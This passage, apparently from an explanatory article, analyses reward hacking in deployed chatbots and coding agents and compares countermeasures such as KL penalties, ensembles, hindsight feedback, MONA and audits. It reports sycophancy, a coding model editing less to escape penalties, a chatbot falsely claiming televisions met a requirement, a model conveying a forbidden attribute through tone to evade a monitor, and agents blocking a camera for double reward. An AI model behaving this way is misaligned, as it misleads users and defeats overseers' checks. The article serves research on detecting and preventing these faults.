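Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Asking a clarifying question postponed the edit, so Composer couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask questions when an edit was risky, and it began to edit less often. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, though it doesn't explain how.

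Penalising every question would have been a poor solution, because asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. The models that predicted users' thumbs ratings for Meta's characters had the opposite fault, because they favoured long answers over questions. In both products, the value of a question depends on what happens later, but the reward for asking it did not account for that. Training produced too many questions where the alternative risked punishment, and too few where it could earn praise.

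### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

These products were trained on different user reactions, but the unwanted behaviour usually arose in one of two ways. Users reacted to some answers for reasons other than quality, and some poor outcomes received no score.

| Behaviour | What the reward missed | How the developers found out |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Users also approve of validation | Testers had doubts, then the public complained |
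| Farewells in Meta AI | Users give hearts as they leave | Researchers read conversations and counted "bye" |
| Composer's broken tool calls | Training discarded invalid calls | Cursor doesn't say |
| Composer's clarifying questions | Unwritten code couldn't be penalised | Monitoring showed fewer edits |

Version 12 of Meta's characters is a less clear example of reward hacking. Its developers don't identify a single trick behind its high scores, which they attribute to training that pushed its answers beyond those the reward model could judge.

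Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will object if the model doesn't help, so each hack serves as a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want.

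That last condition assumes what is in dispute, because a reward that captured exactly what users wanted would leave nothing to hack. The rest of the argument has some support. Unlike a simulated environment, a deployed product has users who can complain on social media. GPT-4o's users exposed its flattery, and OpenAI began reversing the update within days.

But the complaints that exposed the problem with GPT-4o didn't come through the reward. In the A/B test, real users rated the new version favourably and returned to it more often, and OpenAI acted only when people described the problem in words. Meta's users likewise gave more hearts to the chatbot that kept saying goodbye. At Cursor, engineers found at least one of the two hacks by watching a metric other than the reward. Real users help only if developers look at more than their ratings, and the GPT-4o testers' doubts show that even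 this isn't enough if developers still base the final decision on ratings.

The claim is more plausible for code than for conversation, because a programmer who asks for a working feature can run it, while someone who asks whether a business idea is good may not find out for years. Even with code, though, Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, which is enough time to notice a crash but not a security flaw that nobody exploits for months. In the experiment with hired evaluators, people who could run the programs still approved almost half of the wrong ones after the model was trained.

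A live test can also mislead because users change what they ask for. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an invented example with two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but on difficult requests the better model succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%. The better model's first drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to bring it harder requests next. In the second round, the better model receives mostly difficult requests and succeeds 72% of the time. The weaker model receives mostly routine ones and succeeds 83% of the time, so an A/B test would favour it.

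The same effect lets a policy raise its score by steering people toward easy requests, without improving its answer to any of them. Fewer dissatisfied messages to Composer could mean that it writes better code, or that users have stopped giving it the tasks it handles badly. Li's argument is theoretical and doesn't show that this happened at Cursor. A company can check for this by giving both versions of the model the same recorded requests and by reporting how the mix of tasks changed during the live test. Cursor's fixed tests would show a serious loss of ability, but they can't show how much of a 3% fall in complaints came from easier work.

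## Countermeasures and how well they work

Most of the fixes at OpenAI, Meta and Cursor were patches. Someone noticed a bad habit, and the developers changed whatever had encouraged it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that patching works only if somebody can tell that the behaviour is bad. More general countermeasures change part of the training process, so they may also reduce faults nobody has noticed. A developer can limit how strongly training optimises for the reward, improve the reward model, change how several rewards are combined, or change when and what people judge.

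### Limiting optimisation

KL penalties and early stopping work because strong preferences take effect before weak ones. Suppose raters prefer the right quantity of baking soda 80% of the time, and the chatbot initially gives the right and wrong quantities equally often. As in the earlier example, they also prefer agreement with a user's mistake 55% of the time, and the chatbot starts by agreeing 30% of the time. The formula for the best policy then gives these rates:

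| Optimisation pressure (1/β) | Gives the right quantity | Agrees with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 34% |
| 3 | 98% | 44% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 96% |

At a pressure of 3, training has gained nearly all the benefit, while agreement has risen by only 14 points. But to choose that setting, a developer must know which of the two preferences is a mistake. If only one reader in ten could spot a wrong quantity, the right quantity would also win just 55% of comparisons. No KL penalty could then strengthen the preference for right quantities without also strengthening the equally strong preference for agreement.

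Farquhar and colleagues similarly object that the distance between a policy and its reference model doesn't measure how dangerous an answer is or how hard it is to judge, so developers who can't detect reward hacking have little basis for setting the penalty.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit for rewards from automatic checkers. Suppose a checker accepts two types of answer, A and B, but only A is correct. The checker's verdicts, and any penalty based only on those verdicts and the policy, would be the same if only B were correct, so training would produce the same policy. A penalty that makes B rarer would then make correct answers rarer. No such penalty can therefore guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers. The same reasoning applies to thumbs-up feedback if readers approve both types of answer.

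### Ensembles and unusual answers

An ensemble combines several reward models trained separately, so that one model's mistake counts for less. Suppose three models score a correct baking answer 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. They score a wrong answer with an invented citation 0.6, 0.5 and 2.5, because only the third has learned to favour citations. Averaging the scores ranks the wrong answer higher, 1.2 to 1.0. A more cautious method is to use the lowest score, which ranks the correct answer higher, 0.9 to 0.5. Another is to subtract a penalty when the models disagree.

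Taking the average or the minimum score from an ensemble of three reward models doesn't help if all three learned from readers who like crisp answers. A crisp wrong answer might score 1.3, 1.4 and 1.3, so it wins by either measure, and the models hardly disagree. Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) both found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, but the second study also found that they don't eliminate it.

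Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take a different approach called an information bottleneck. Their reward model compresses each answer into a vector before scoring it. Training maximises

(information about people's preference) − κ × (other information about the answer),

where κ sets how strongly the model compresses. The aim is to discard features, such as length, that happen to accompany good answers in the data but don't explain people's choices.

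The researchers trained policies from four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare their answers. The table shows the information-bottleneck policy's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, against three rivals. Two used an ordinary reward model, one with a KL penalty and one without. The third used the average score of an ensemble. A smaller difference suggests a stronger rival.

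| Base model | Helpfulness: ordinary | Helpfulness: with KL penalty | Helpfulness: ensemble | Harmlessness: ordinary | Harmlessness: with KL penalty | Harmlessness: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 44.6 | 54.5 | 33.9 | 56.0 | 6.5 | 42.5 |
| Mistral | 66.9 | 61.4 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 57.7 | 47.4 | 12.8 | 63.8 | −8.1 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3 | 20.4 | 51.0 | 16.0 | 62.7 | −2.2 | 41.0 |

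The ensemble consistently did better against the new method than the single reward model did. The KL penalty helped a lot with harmlessness, where policies trained with it roughly matched the new method. It helped much less with helpfulness, where it seems to have made the two Llama models' answers worse. These comparisons are indirect, since each of the other methods was tested only against the new one, but they suggest that the best countermeasure depends on the task.

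#### Detecting hacked answers

The compressed vectors also help detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label answers that showed common signs of it, and found that the vectors of these answers lay unusually far from those of answers written before reinforcement learning. They measured this distance with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the earlier answers vary in each direction. If the earlier answers have a standard deviation of 2 in one coordinate and 0.5 in another, uncorrelated one, a shift of 2 counts as a distance of 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

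A developer can flag any answer whose distance would occur less than 1% of the time among ordinary answers. A rise in the flagged share to well above 1% during training is a warning to stop. The distance can also serve as a penalty. On harmlessness, the new method with this penalty beat the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty by 27 points for Llama 2, 25 for Mistral and 7 for Qwen. Its lead over the new method without the penalty was smaller, at 4 points on helpfulness and 23 on harmlessness for Llama 2.

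GPT-4 both labelled the hacked answers and judged the winners, so neither result covers faults that GPT-4 misses. The method also targets only some kinds of error. A bottleneck keeps whatever predicts people's choices, including crispness if readers choose crisp answers. The distance reveals only unusual answers, which might include unusually good ones. The chatbot in the baking example gave the spoon-for-spoon advice half the time before any feedback, so that advice wouldn't stand out.

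### Setting a minimum instead of a weight

Developers often combine several rewards in a weighted sum, which lets a gain in one offset a loss in another. Suppose a plain answer is accurate 90% of the time and has an approval score of 1.0, while a flattering answer is accurate 60% of the time and has an approval score of 1.4. If the reward is approval plus accuracy, the plain answer gets 1.9 and the flattering one 2.0. Doubling the weight on accuracy reverses the order, with 2.8 for the plain answer and 2.6 for the flattering one. But if training then produces a more flattering answer with the same accuracy and an approval score of 1.9, that answer gets 3.1, more than the plain answer's 2.8.

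A constraint sets a minimum instead. For example, training could maximise approval only among answers that are accurate at least 85% of the time. Both flattering answers fail this test, however much approval they earn. A training procedure can enforce the minimum by raising the weight on accuracy whenever accuracy falls below it. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived works similarly, since it is just large enough to stop sycophancy from growing.

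If the minimum applied only to the average and not to each answer, it would still let a policy target a gullible minority, as Williams and colleagues observed policies doing. A policy that gave 2% of users the flattering answer and everyone else the plain one would be accurate 89.4% of the time, which is above the 85% minimum. Applying the minimum separately to each kind of question and user would prevent this, but would require enough accurate labels for every group.

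Han and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, a constraint of this kind for Meta AI's hearts. Any such constraint is only as good as its measure of accuracy or helpfulness. If a reward model supplies the measure, the policy can learn to exploit that model too. A constraint also protects only the qualities that a developer thought to include.

### Asking after the consequences are known

Someone who rates baking advice before baking has to predict how the cake will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model first simulates what the user would do after the conversation and what would happen next. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating. The simulator can work out the outcome without relying on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains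 nothing by making the user too optimistic.

The researchers tested the method with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the user had to ask about them. Buying a product that didn't meet the user's requirement had a value of −1, and buying nothing had a value of 0. Buying a product that met the requirement had a value equal to the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the user paid, so a user who paid twice the lowest price got 0.5.

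A 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the users and the outcomes of their decisions, and supplied about 10,000 training comparisons for each task. When it judged conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of users' decisions fell below zero. One trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a user needed, though neither did. When the Llama model judged conversations with hindsight, after seeing the simulated outcomes, both satisfaction and true value rose.

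The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from one of two 8-billion-parameter chatbots. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale, first right after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
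| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were practically the same, so an A/B test based on thumbs up or down would have shown no difference between a chatbot that most participants came to regret using and one that usually helped them. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, at least when the outcome is easy to check.

People tested the chatbots, but none of the training feedback came from people. Shopping is also an easy case, because a product either meets a stated requirement or doesn't. It would be hard to simulate what happens after someone ends a relationship or starts a business, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. Participants who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so that rating couldn't show whether the advice had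 talked them out of a good purchase.

The chatbot could also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. It can't improve a simulated outcome by lying about a product, but it could steer users toward products that the simulator overrates. Training with hindsight also reduced sycophancy in general only slightly. On a separate test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the one trained with hindsight 0.667.

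### Approving each step without waiting for the outcome

Hindsight feedback is less safe when the policy can tamper with the outcome or the evidence of it. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) therefore keeps outcomes out of the reward. The policy learns only from the reward for its current step, as TAMER's agents did, and an overseer includes in that reward an estimate of how useful the step will be later. For example, the overseer could reward a clarifying question immediately because it expects the question to lead to a better answer.

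Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which was rewarded according to how many of those tests it passed. The test-writing step earned a reward if the tests were correct, however easy they were. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the program then passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so easy tests lead to 1.9 and thorough ones to 1.5. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn 0.9 and the program's score doesn't count towards the test-writing step, so training doesn't favour easy tests.

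In the experiment, ordinary training produced easy tests, high measured reward and bad programs. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both used the same step-by-step rewards, so the improvement came from the shorter horizon, not from better information.

In another task, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor didn't detect this. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model scored about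 as well as it could without that information.

#### What MONA costs

MONA removes only the incentive for plans that need several steps. As Farquhar and colleagues note, it doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a sycophantic answer earns approval in a single step. The policy can still gain by persuading the overseer that a step will turn out well.

A system trained with MONA also can't easily learn a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. The researchers cite a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. For the systems of early 2025, they preferred closer monitoring to MONA, which they meant for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

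The protection also depends on how the overseer forms its approval. In one version of the loan task, the overseer based its approval on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the job. The policy then learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the reward hacking returned.

In a third experiment, an agent pushes a box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the task after the first box, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second one and collect a double reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original released data that agents did this 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA and exact approval, they never did, and they completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

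Heath then replaced the exact approval with scores from models trained on 512 examples to predict intended and hacked behaviour. In the best run, the agents showed no reward hacking, but they did the task properly only 11.9% of the time and otherwise failed. This is poor evidence that learned approval is safe, because the agents could hardly do the task at all. They may have learned too little, since training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

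Farquhar and colleagues consider approval in advance safer for very capable systems, and regard their loan result as a warning about hindsight feedback. Hindsight feedback suits a shopping chatbot recommending televisions, because the chatbot can't change a television's resolution and the outcome is therefore good evidence about its advice. If a programming agent writes its own tests, it controls the evidence, so its overseer should use approval in advance rather than rely on the results.

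### Spending careful labels where they matter

An audit is a careful check of whether an approved answer is correct. For baking advice, an auditor might consult a reliable reference or bake the cake instead of asking another reader. Audits supply information that the ordinary training record lacks. Moya and colleagues show that one can't tell from this record which accepted answers are wrong, or even whether any are.

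Training directly against the errors that audits uncover can also make correct answers rarer, because the same parameters produce both. Moya and colleagues therefore adjust the correction. Let g be the gradient of the overall acceptance rate and h the gradient of the probability of the audited errors. The correction is

−λ · [ h − ( (g · h) / ‖g‖² ) · g ],

where λ sets its strength. The second term removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. If the checker accepts every correct answer, acceptance consists of correct answers plus accepted errors, so whatever probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers. This holds exactly only for very small steps and if the audits cover the errors well.

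The experiment used a toy task in which a language model with half a billion parameters replaced digits according to given rules. An automatic checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so a model could earn full reward by copying the hint. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted answer and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter.

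The small difference between full and partial auditing is encouraging, but the task had one dominant trick, so each audited copy of the hint helped suppress all the others. Readers approve bad answers for many reasons, so a model would probably learn less from a single audit. A quarter of all accepted answers is also far more than people could check by hand while training a chatbot.

#### Choosing what to audit

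A developer who can audit only a few answers could focus on the kinds for which readers' approval is least reliable. Suppose readers approve 10,000 answers. Of these, 9,000 are plain recipes with a 1% error rate, and 1,000 agree with a user's claim and have a 30% error rate. Auditing 500 answers at random would uncover about 20 errors, while auditing 400 of the agreeing answers and 100 of the recipes would uncover about 121.

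The second plan would make errors in recipes look rarer than they are unless the developer corrected for it. Each audited recipe stands for 90 recipes and each audited agreeing answer for 2.5, so training has to weight them accordingly. Moya and colleagues describe this weighting and note that large weights make the correction noisy. Any kind of answer that has no chance of being audited stays unprotected. Their experiment chose answers to audit at random, and they leave open how best to select them.

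Auditors also have to be able to tell whether an output is correct. Wen and colleagues' evaluators often couldn't, even though they could run the programs they were judging. Auditors who judged no better would put in more effort and make the same mistakes.

Most of these methods address errors by judges or reward models. Only audits can also directly address who gives feedback and what a missing rating means, because the developer, rather than the user, chooses which answers get a label. For this, audits would have to include unrated answers, not just accepted ones as in the experiment.

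| Method | Judge's error | Selection of judges | Silence | Reward-model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Delays its growth | Delays its effect | Delays its effect | Delays exploitation |
| Ensemble | No, since all members learn it | No | No | Reduces errors that members don't share |
| Information bottleneck | No, if the error predicts people's choices | No | No | Drops irrelevant features and flags unusual answers |
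| Minimum accuracy | Only if accuracy labels come from better judges | Only if those labels cover all groups | Only if those labels cover unrated answers | Only if the accuracy measure is reliable |
| Hindsight feedback | Yes, if the outcome exposes the error | No | No | No |
| MONA | Only for plans that take several steps | No | No | Only for plans that take several steps |
| Audits | Yes, if auditors can find the truth | Yes, if the developer samples all users | Yes, if audits include unrated answers | Yes, if audits keep up with the policy's new answers |
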